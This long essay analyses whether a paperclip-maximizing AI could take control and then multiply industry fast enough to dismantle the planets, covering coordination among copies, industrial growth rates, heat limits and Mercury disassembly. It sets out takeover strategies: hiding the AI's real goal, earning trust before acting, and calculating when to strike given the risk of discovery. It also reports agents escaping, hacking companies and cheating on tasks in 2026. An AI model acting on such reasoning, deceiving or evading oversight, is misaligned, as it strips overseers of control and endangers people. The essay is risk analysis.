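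Problems in the "too hard" category may also become solvable with greater intelligence. Until November 2026, no mathematician had been clever enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could predict the shape of a protein by thought alone, either. AI made both possible. When the cleverest people do no better on a problem than fairly clever ones, it may be because the problem needs more intelligence than either group has, not because intelligence is useless. Politics still differs from these examples, because nobody can check a political plan the way a proof-checker checks a theorem.

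After reading his critics, Hanania gave up part of his argument. One of them pointed out that you can drive from Los Angeles to New York without modelling every driver in between, by heading roughly the right way and avoiding whatever is about to hit you. Hanania agreed that complexity theory now seemed the wrong way to approach the problem. He took most seriously the reply that killing people is easier than controlling them, so an AI wouldn't have to understand politics.

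That reply works better for an AI that wants only destruction. A paperclip maximizer wants factories, and while people run the power stations, killing them would also switch off the AI. It would have to control people, or at least keep them working, until it had machines to replace them.

### People and copies

Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and the government gives him authority. Patel adds that extreme power may be less closely linked to abstract reasoning than to height.

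This is good evidence about people, but all people have roughly the same kind of brain, have the same number of hours in a day, and can be in only one place at a time. Anyone who wants to do something large has to recruit others, so the ability to attract followers matters more than a few extra points of IQ. Many physicists also don't want to run the world. None of this has to be true of an AI that wants power and can run a million copies of itself.

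Patel's other evidence supports the opposite conclusion about AI. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ correlates only modestly with income for individuals, but that a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Jones thinks this is because intelligent people make each other more productive. National IQ figures are unreliable for many countries, and wealth and schooling raise test scores, so the national correlation doesn't prove much about causes. But if Jones is right, a large population of AI copies should resemble an unusually capable country more than an unusually clever person. Britain, for example, gained a lot from having many inventors like Trevithick, although he gained little himself.

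According to one reply to Patel's essay, thousands of nearly identical copies, with a physicist's understanding and a politician's social sense, might pursue a shared goal in ways people couldn't prevent. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* likewise sets superintelligence aside and considers what would happen if many AIs with human-like research and planning abilities coordinated to overthrow humanity. The villain in Pinker's example had to find accomplices and keep them loyal, but an AI with copies of itself might not have to.

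Both arguments assume that the copies cooperate against people. But a copy that has spent a month advising a hospital has had different experiences from one that has been writing software, and a single copy that reported the plot could ruin it. Some evidence about whether AIs would cooperate comes from a September 2026 post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) for the anniversary of their book. They recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and they argued with each other and chose leaders. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien are campaigning for a halt to AI development, and words like "civilizations" make the agents sound grander than they may have been. Still, the agents did cooperate without permission, and the public didn't learn of it until the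 end of July, though the agents failed to gain any lasting control.

Copies can make many more attempts, but each attempt also risks discovery, so their value depends a lot on how people respond to the first copy they catch. Suppose each attempt to gain an important position has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and a 1 in 10 chance of discovery. If discovering one copy stops only that copy, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the first discovery leads people to shut down every copy, the AI's chance of success is only about 1%, however many attempts it planned.

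### Without the near-magical abilities

Nintil's essay considers an AI without the powers that many takeover stories rely on and that sceptics find hard to believe. It assumes that there is no nanotechnology beyond what biology can already do, that no discovery radically empowers the AI, that the AI can improve itself only a little, and that it is no better at manipulating people than the best human con artist. The AI's remaining advantages are speed, memory and better planning.

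One way to picture such an AI is as a company the size of Google whose staff share thoughts directly, remember everything they want to, and think a hundred times faster than normal. Much of what slows a real company down would disappear, including most meetings, layers of management, and the loss of knowledge when someone leaves. Nintil concludes that this company could threaten humanity's existence given enough time.

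The essay reaches this conclusion despite accepting much of the case for diminishing returns. It expresses doubt that anyone could predict society well enough to start a civil war through a chain of small, odd events. It also argues that even a brilliant speaker can't persuade people to adopt an arbitrary goal. Hitler rose to power by exploiting a humiliation that many Germans already felt, and no speaker could have convinced them that paperclips were the only thing worth making. A paperclip maximizer would therefore have to win support for something else and keep its real goal secret.

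The conclusion is more limited than it may sound, because Nintil assumes that all safety work has failed and gives the AI an openly destructive goal. "Enough time" could also mean longer than a few decades. But the essay answers people who reject the whole danger because nanomachines sound absurd, since a large, fast, well-coordinated organisation that nobody can inspect would be dangerous with ordinary technology.

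### Chips, electricity and labour

An AI's abilities depend on where it is. Nintil observes that a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. Even in a modern city, the AI needs electricity, cooling and technicians to replace failed parts. Large models run only on specialised hardware, most of which is in a limited number of data centres. GPT-3, a model from 2020, already needed about 350 gigabytes of memory. People could cut off the power to the data centres or, if they were frightened enough, destroy them.

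Human labour is also a check on human rulers. Fisher points out in *Liberty by Design* that companies, governments and armies all fail if enough people walk out, and that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians. A fully automated institution has no staff who can refuse. Fisher worries mainly about the people at the top of such institutions, but an AI running one would benefit in the same way. Every job that people automate for ordinary commercial reasons makes the AI less dependent on humans.

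This gives an AI with hostile goals a strong reason to avoid open conflict at first. *AI can win a conflict against us* describes a similar progression, in which a weak AI might obey, one about as powerful as humanity might trade, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. A paperclip maximizer would lose almost nothing by waiting ten years, because the planets will still be there. Meanwhile, it could be useful, earn trust, and receive more authority. Patel's account of power therefore describes both an obstacle to taking power by cleverness alone and a way for an AI to gain it.

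People already delegate a lot of work to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. People can withdraw this authority over work, and it would become control only if they no longer could.

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because somebody may discover its goal or replace it with a newer model. Suppose it has a 5% chance of taking control if it acts today, and an 80% chance in five years, when robots are common. If the risk of discovery or replacement is 20% each year, it has a 33% chance of lasting five years. Waiting then gives it a 26% chance of taking control, which is better than acting today. If the yearly risk is 50%, waiting gives it only a 2.5% chance, so it does better by acting at once, although it will probably fail.

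Companies now replace their models within months, which on these numbers makes an early, unsuccessful attempt to take control more likely than a patient plot, unless the AI expects its successor to share its goal. An early failure would be a useful warning if people recognised it and acted on it.

### Rival AIs

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outthink the world. If several AIs have similar abilities, one that tries to take over has to overcome the others as well as humanity. Hanania expects people to build some of these AIs specifically to deal with dangerous ones. The defenders would be as fast as the attacker and have legal access to the police, the banks and the power grid.

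*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. As long as progress is gradual, no single model is likely to have a decisive lead. In a very fast takeoff, however, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability.

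However, rival AIs may not side with humans. One of Hanania's readers imagined a future in which many AIs had become rich and worked together to protect their position when people decided to do something about it. The control reading of the paperclip claim requires one AI with one goal to win. If ten AIs with different goals shared power, humans might permanently lose control, but most of the solar system would still not become paperclips. Competition is therefore a better objection to the paperclip claim than to the general fear of losing control.

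Governments are also rivals, and they might act before an AI has gained any control. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a proposal that states should deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the projects. He thinks a country that sees a rival close to superintelligence might consider preventive action, including war, because it could soon be too late. Such action would be a serious obstacle to a takeover, but it could also be a catastrophe itself.

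### What limits the risk today

Anthropic publishes assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model has goals its developers didn't intend.

METR examined this claim in October. According to Mowshowitz, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

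The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that nobody redacted anything and that their conclusions stayed the same.

A model may pose little risk because its goals are safe, or because it is too weak to do much harm whatever its goals are. Current models' weaknesses in planning and reliability suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Protection that comes from weakness disappears as capabilities improve, so a low risk rating for one model is little evidence that its successors will be safe. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

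### Slowing down

If humans are protected partly because AI's capabilities are limited, slowing the growth of those capabilities prolongs that protection. Amodei (2026) called for such a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

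The delay shows that people still control whether the next model gets trained, and that a company will give up some of its lead for safety. But it probably offers little protection against takeover, because a company can keep doing research while one training run is on hold, and its competitors don't have to wait.

Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he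 would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

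## How fast automated industry could multiply

An AI that took control would begin with the mines, power stations and factories that people had already built. These are tiny compared with what the solar system could support. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. To use a noticeable share of the Sun's output, the AI's industry would have to double dozens of times.

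In an industrial explosion, automated factories build more automated factories, so physical production grows rapidly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a network of factories whose machines make parts for other machines. No single robot has to copy itself, because the network as a whole can produce everything in it. A modern economy can nearly do this already, since it can build more steel mills, trucks and power stations, though not more workers.

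Economies grow slowly today because an extra factory is useless if nobody is free to work in it. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do every job, factories could build the robots to staff them, and nearly all output could go into building more industry.

### The slowest part sets the pace

In a simple model, an economy contains only factories and power stations, and each factory needs one power station to run. In a year, a factory can build either four more factories or one power station. A new factory and its power station therefore take 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 years of one factory's work, so the economy grows at a rate of 1/1.25 = 0.8 a year. New factories start building as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in about 10 months (0.69, the natural logarithm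 of 2, divided by 0.8).

If factories become ten times easier to build, the doubling time falls only from 10 months to 8.5, because nearly all the work goes into power stations. If power stations instead become twice as easy to build, it falls to 6 months.

A real economy has hundreds of industries that all need each other's products. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. This means finding the mix of industries in which all expand at the same rate and none produces more than the others can use.

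### The calculation with 398 industries

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies von Neumann's method to the US economy. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He added data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder's essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But that projection covered five years of fairly ordinary growth, and an industrial explosion would take the economy much further from anything in the tables.

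Binder assumed that robots and computers do all the work, that the economy reinvests everything it produces, and that production methods don't improve. He priced a robot body at $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. The cost of computing to replace human thought is much less certain, because plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain differ by a factor of 10,000.

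The central result is a growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling in under 11 months. This assumes factories run day and night, with realistic breaks for maintenance. If they kept today's working hours, doubling would take about 15 months.

Expensive robots would slow growth less than one might expect. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing workers took ten times as much computing, the growth rate would fall to 0.46 a year, and doubling would take 18 months. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%. Construction rises from about 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%, while almost no consumer goods are made.

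Binder then added several things that slow growth. The table shows how their effects build up when factories run day and night.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Also twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
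| Also some output going to human consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last row describes an economy that still serves people. A paperclip maximizer in full control would have no reason to leave anything for consumption, except to keep alive the people it still needed.

### Ores, fuel and delays

Miners dig the richest deposits first, so each further tonne of metal takes more rock and machinery. Binder expects that over the first several doublings, mining will come to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about one and a half times as much for iron. Together, these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

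Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough factories and equipment to make the economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. In a fully electric economy, the growth rate would be 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and batteries, at the costs projected for 2030. Either way, the economy would double in around a year and a half. The solar figure is probably optimistic, since it includes only four hours of storage and a factory that runs all night needs more.

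Construction delays have a less obvious effect. While a factory is going up, the steel and concrete in it produce nothing, and the faster the economy could otherwise be growing, the more growth it loses by waiting. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a simple model. If growth without any delay would be a, and everything takes a time τ to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies

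g = a × e^(−gτ)

Here is what happens when the delay is six months.

| Growth rate without the delay | Growth rate with it | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.5 months |
| 80 | 5.4 | 1.5 months |

Machines that are a hundred times more productive make growth only nine times faster. An economy would need much shorter delays as well as much more productive machines to double every month.

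Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install some materials near the end. Robot crews working day and night might finish a factory in three to six months, so assuming an average delay of six months isn't especially optimistic for an automated economy.

Choosing production methods to suit cheap robots could also speed up growth without any new inventions. The third part of the series estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Some comes from using less durable equipment. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold in the thirty years that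 a well-made machine might last, so for most of that time the machine's output is a tiny share of the economy's.

Automated industry could also grow faster by using older production methods. Since 1947, American industry has improved mostly by using more machinery to save labour. This makes sense when workers are expensive, but each dollar of output now requires more equipment. Binder found that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. A robot economy may therefore do better to copy a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery than a modern one with five workers.

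This estimate is less reliable than the one-year figure because it combines several effects whose sizes Binder had to guess from limited data. Still, it shows that assuming today's methods doesn't necessarily overstate the growth rate.

### Starting from today's economy

The growth rates given so far apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Compared with that mix, the American economy has too many shops, homes and hospitals, and far too few machine-tool plants. Someone has to build more of these plants first, using the few that exist.

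Binder modelled this change with a simpler table of 71 industries. If AI that could do all human work arrived today, electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two, according to the essay. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Electricity is slow to expand because the economy already uses so much of it and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. After the first couple of doublings, the mix of industries would be close to ideal, and growth would approach its maximum rate.

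An AI might begin with a small automated sector and let it outgrow the rest of the economy. If the sector starts at a thousandth of the size of the economy and doubles every year, it catches up in ten years. If it starts at a hundredth, it takes a little under seven. Starting ten times larger saves only about three years, so an AI that took over a single industrial region would not be very far behind one that took over a whole country.

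In either case, the maximizer depends on existing mines, ports and power stations while it builds replacements, so a war that destroyed much of this equipment could leave it starting several doublings behind.

### Energy payback time

The energy needed to make solar panels limits how fast solar-powered industry can grow. A panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to make, mostly in refining and shaping its materials. If the payback time is a year and all of the output goes into making more panels, growth can't exceed 100% a year, compounded continuously, so doubling takes at least 0.69 years, or about 8 months. This limit holds even if labour and machinery cost nothing.

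Today's solar panels have a payback time of around a year. Much of the material in them is there so that they survive 25 years outdoors, and an economy that doubles every few months has little use for a panel that lasts so long. Suppose a panel were a thin plastic film, built to last one year, that took 4 million joules per square metre to make. In a sunny place it might deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, counting nights. The payback time would then be

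4,000,000 joules / 40 watts = 100,000 seconds

which is about 28 hours.

Running a factory on these panels would also require cables, converters, batteries and a thousand kilometres of power line. The whole system would take longer than the panels alone to generate the energy used to make it, something like ten days. The factories that make this equipment also take energy to build and time to start working, so a power system of this kind probably couldn't double in less than about two weeks. Nobody yet manufactures such panels on a large scale, and the batteries would need materials that have lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

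The payback time only sets a maximum growth rate. Even if power systems had a payback time of two weeks, slow production of robots, chips or machine tools could still hold back growth. So the calculation makes doubling in a day look very implausible for industry that depends on an electricity grid. Doubling in a month remains possible, but the calculation doesn't show that anyone could achieve it.

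### From human hands to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear phones or other sensors so that it can watch what they do and advise them in real time. It also coordinates large projects. Better individual performance might double output, better-run organisations might triple it, and office workers who move into manual jobs might double it again. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten.

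The tenfold estimate looks high. The plant figures Binder used suggest that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, and he thinks AI could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. Adding workers also wouldn't raise output much if they had to share the same machines. Even if the estimate is right, this stage would double output just over three times and couldn't be repeated, because there would be no more workers to recruit.

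In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that a population of robots capable of all physical work could double in about one year.

One method compares the value of what factories make with the value of the factories themselves. Each year, American manufacturing produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so reproducing them would take about two years. Good management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

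The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot takes to pay for itself. If it costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, that takes five months. But that price is realistic only if the manufacturer can spread the cost of a factory over many years. Doubling the number of robots in five months means building new factories that quickly, which would cost much more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

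These estimates are cruder than Binder's, but three rough methods with partly different data all give about a year. They all assume, however, that machines can do every job in the chain.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything. Small things can take in material faster for their size, and small organisms generally multiply faster than large ones. Bacteria can double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines, so Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. From this they conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast robots could eventually multiply.

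The evidence for this stage is much weaker. The one-year estimate is based on existing factories and records of their output, while the nanotechnology estimate is based on animals that do a completely different job. Fruit flies grow by eating sugar and yeast made by other organisms, and they can't smelt metal or build electric motors. They show that something complicated can copy itself in days when it has the right food, but not that a machine able to rebuild all of industry could do the same. It is also disputed whether general-purpose nanomachines can be built at all. Davidson and Hadshar call their article a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

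Small-scale machinery may be a useful step between today's factories and nanomachines. An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series pointed out that many industrial processes run five times faster if the equipment is five times smaller. By his estimate, a small-scale machine shop could double in about five weeks, and its owners could later use it to build full-sized machines. Some processes don't speed up this way, and the estimate covers only a workshop, not everything from mines to chip factories. But it relies on ordinary metalworking, so it is easier to test than a claim about moving single atoms.

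### Robots in November 2026

Google DeepMind announced a robot-control model on 10 November 2026, in Carolina Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The model uses camera images and instructions to work out how the robot should move. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

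DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Depending on the task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, and it worked 20% to 30% faster.

These are good results for a machine that has to see and handle loose objects. But 凤凰网 notes that DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long it worked or whether it kept up with the line. One failure in 25 is also a lot for a factory without people. If a job has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake 44% of the time. With 100 steps, that falls to under 2%. A robot that notices a dropped bracket can pick it up again, so the rate of mistakes it can't detect or undo matters most.

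Binder argues that control has always been the main obstacle, and that the mechanical parts are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. People farm and weld with split-hook artificial hands, which have two stiff fingers and no sense of touch. An AI could also redesign the work, for example by building a drill into a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't need fingers to hold it.

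This is persuasive about what robots could do with a good enough controller. The Mercedes trial shows the controllers are improving, but sorting brackets is much easier than repairing a furnace that has failed in an unexpected way.

### Chip factories and other weak links

Chip production could be the slowest part of automated industry to grow. Advanced chip factories are among the most complicated things people build, and they depend on machines that very few companies can make. If every robot needs a chip and chip production can double only every three years, the number of robots will eventually double only every three years too.

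Binder's calculation doesn't show chip production slowing growth much. Chips make up a small share of the fastest-growing economy, so it could put much more effort into making them without growing much more slowly. When he gave every industry its own delay, including extra time to get chip plants working, the growth rate was still 0.68 a year. That figure assumes builders match the fastest construction times on record and never wait for a permit. An AI would also only have to copy today's chip-making machines, which is much easier than inventing their successors, and many robots could use older chips.

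This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the question. A table that treats the whole semiconductor industry as one row can't show a shortage of one kind of lens. Chip production could also keep up with the first few doublings and then fall behind.

The economists Jones and Tonetti make a more general case for slow growth. They point out that machines have improved much faster than people at the tasks they do, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines. But making a product requires all of its tasks, so once machines are very good at most of them, the tasks still done by people limit output. In their model, growth accelerates, but very slowly. The remaining human tasks play the same role as the power stations in the two-part economy.

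Binder replies that if people have to keep doing one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 can move to that one, so production can grow 20-fold before the economy runs out of workers. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

Twentyfold growth would transform human life, but it is only 4.3 doublings. Even if people were needed for just one task in a thousand, growth would reach its limit after ten doublings. Turning the solar system into paperclips would take many more, so machines would have to take over every essential task. If an AI had no human workers, a single part that its robots couldn't make could stop growth once the stockpile ran out.

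### Whether anyone would allow it

When Vasco Grilo introduced Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objected that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. He is right, because an economy's maximum growth rate isn't enough to predict how fast it will grow. Countries have often grown more slowly than they could have because voters wanted other things, and most people would probably object to an economy that turned all its output into more factories.

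Binder answers that competition would make restraint hard to maintain. If a state banned the robots, its neighbour would still get rich from them. If one country reinvested everything and another of the same size reinvested half, the first would have about twice as much industry after two years, and industry can produce weapons. Binder thinks some country would eventually allow the robots.

Competition is a good reason to expect fast growth but doesn't guarantee it. Governments could, for example, slow growth by restricting the few companies that make essential parts. This would be much easier before the robots could make those parts themselves.

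For the paperclip claim, the objection applies mainly before a takeover. A maximizer already in control would have reason to expand as fast as possible, because early factories build all the later ones. The likelihood of an industrial explosion would then depend on how likely such an AI was to exist and take control. If people had already built a large automated economy for their own reasons, the AI would start several doublings ahead.

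### Counting the doublings

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and reflects the rest, mostly from clouds, ice and deserts. The absorbed power is about 6,000 times what humanity uses. Since 2¹³ is about 8,000, humanity's energy use would exceed it after 13 doublings. Reaching the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would take 44 doublings from today's level.

Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the physical limits give nearly the same total, about 41 doublings. They estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times today's energy, and that expanding into space could multiply that by another billion.

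The time this takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Sunlight the Earth absorbs (13 doublings) | The whole solar output (44 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 195 years | 660 years |
| 2 years | 26 years | 88 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 1 month | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |

A doubling time of 15 years means growth of almost 5% a year, faster than the world economy usually grows. At that pace, turning the solar system into paperclips would take centuries longer than the claim allows. With a doubling time of one year, the AI would reach the limits of the Earth well within a few decades, but would take a little longer than most people mean by "a few decades" to use the Sun's whole output. The slow start from today's mix of industries would add about four years to each figure in that row.

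Doubling times could also shorten as industry grows. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how quickly prices fall in other industries as production grows, and expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the doubling time halves. If it halves after every three doublings, starting at one year and falling to a minimum of one month, the first 13 doublings take 5.7 years and all 44 take 8.3 years.

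That calculation relies on a pattern seen during much slower growth. Solar panels and computer chips became cheaper as factories made more of them, but scientists were also working on them for decades, so it is hard to separate the effect of production from the effect of time. If an industry doubled every few weeks, there would be little time to learn from one generation of factories before building the next.

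The count of 44 doublings also assumes the same growth can continue beyond the Earth. No one has built a factory in space that can build another, so the evidence for the first few doublings is far better than for the last thirty.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a motor, a computer or a furnace. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. Human energy use now adds less than 0.02% to the heat from absorbed sunlight, so its direct warming effect is tiny, much smaller than that of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

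That would change quickly in an industrial explosion. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry adds a fraction f to the heat that the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet's absolute temperature has to rise by a factor of (1 + f)^¼ to radiate the extra heat. The average surface temperature today is about 288 degrees above absolute zero, or 15 °C, so the formula gives roughly these results.

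| Industrial heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 9 | 7 °C |
| 100% | 13 | 54 °C |

The real warming would probably be worse, because a hotter atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

These figures apply to energy that wouldn't otherwise have reached the ground, such as nuclear power or sunlight beamed down from space. Solar panels on the Earth's surface add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels on pale desert absorb more than the sand would. But an economy running on them can't use more sunlight than arrives. Growth on Earth runs out after roughly 9 to 13 doublings, whether the limit is heat or the supply of sunlight.

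A paperclip maximizer might not care that a planet 54 °C warmer would kill nearly everyone, but its machines would still need cooling, and chips and engines work worse in hot surroundings. Suppose it built equipment that could operate on an Earth with an average temperature of 100 °C. The planet would then radiate almost three times as much heat as it does today, so industry could release 1.8 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight. That is less than double the industrial heat that would cause 54 °C of warming, so at one doubling a year, the AI would gain about ten months before it had to put nearly all of its new industry in space.

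## The energy, heat and materials needed to take planets apart

A paperclip maximizer that had covered the Earth in factories would still have used only a thin outer layer of it. Most of the planet's iron is in the core, which begins 2,900 kilometres down. The AI also couldn't leave the finished clips in one heap, because ten or twenty kilometres below the top of an Earth-sized heap, the weight above would exceed the strength of steel and crush them. So it would have to lift nearly all of the material off the planet and keep it spread out.

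The least energy this could take is the planet's binding energy, the energy needed to pull all of its matter apart against its own gravity. For a ball of mass M and radius R with the same density throughout, it is

U = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. If two planets have the same density and one has twice the radius, it has eight times the mass and 32 times the binding energy. The Earth's comes to 2.2 × 10³² joules. Mercury's is 1.8 × 10³⁰, more than a hundred times less. Mercury is also the planet closest to the Sun, where solar panels produce the most power, so it is the natural place to start.

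### The plan for Mercury

The best-known plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), who studied how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They estimated that the launches would take the energy the Sun puts out in about six hours, which is why the paper is called *Eternity in six hours*. To collect that energy, they proposed using material from Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

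Robots first build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space, for instance along electromagnetic tracks. Factories turn the rock into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight striking a collector becomes usable power on Mercury. A tenth of that power lifts material, and the rest is lost or goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing. They also assume that half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors and that it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector in the right orbit.

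The first square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight and delivers about 3 billion, of which 300 million go into lifting material off Mercury. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 million joules, so the machines launch 34 kilograms a second. Over five years they launch more than 5 million tonnes, enough for about 680 square kilometres of collectors at the planned 3.9 kilograms per square metre.

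Those collectors then do the same. After the first few rounds the swarm nearly triples every year, and Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days. Four years before that, only 1% or 2% of the planet had been removed.

Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little because exponential growth soon makes up for a bad start, and this is true of some details. A simplified version of their calculation, which treats every kilogram as taking the average amount of energy to lift, gives about 32 years on their assumptions. The results below change one assumption at a time.

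| Assumption | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| As in the plan | 32 years |
| First solar array 100 times larger | 28 years |
| A tenth as much of the energy goes into lifting | 52 years |
| Processing takes ten years instead of five | 58 years |
| Processing takes one year | 9 years |

Starting with a much larger array saves only four years. The processing time matters a great deal, and the five-year figure for it is a guess. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) estimates a far slower start from Mars, with about fifty years between the first spacecraft and a swarm that supplies as much power as humanity uses, which is still a minuscule share of the Sun's output.

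### Waste heat

All of these times ignore heat. The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that Mercury, like the Earth, would have to radiate away the waste heat from the machines on its surface. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the most that a surface can radiate:

P = σAT⁴

P is the power, A is the area, T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Mercury's surface area is about 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres. If the Sun's entire output arrived there and became heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K. The rock and iron that Mercury is made of melt at around 2,000 K and boil at 3,000 K or less.

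Suppose the surface stays at 3,000 K. Each square metre then radiates 4.6 million watts, and the whole planet radiates 3.4 × 10²⁰ watts. Suppose also that the machines produce one joule of heat for every joule of lifting. They can then lift with 3.4 × 10²⁰ watts and no more, so the time needed is

1.8 × 10³⁰ joules / 3.4 × 10²⁰ watts = 5.2 × 10⁹ seconds

which is about 170 years. Cooler machinery is much slower.

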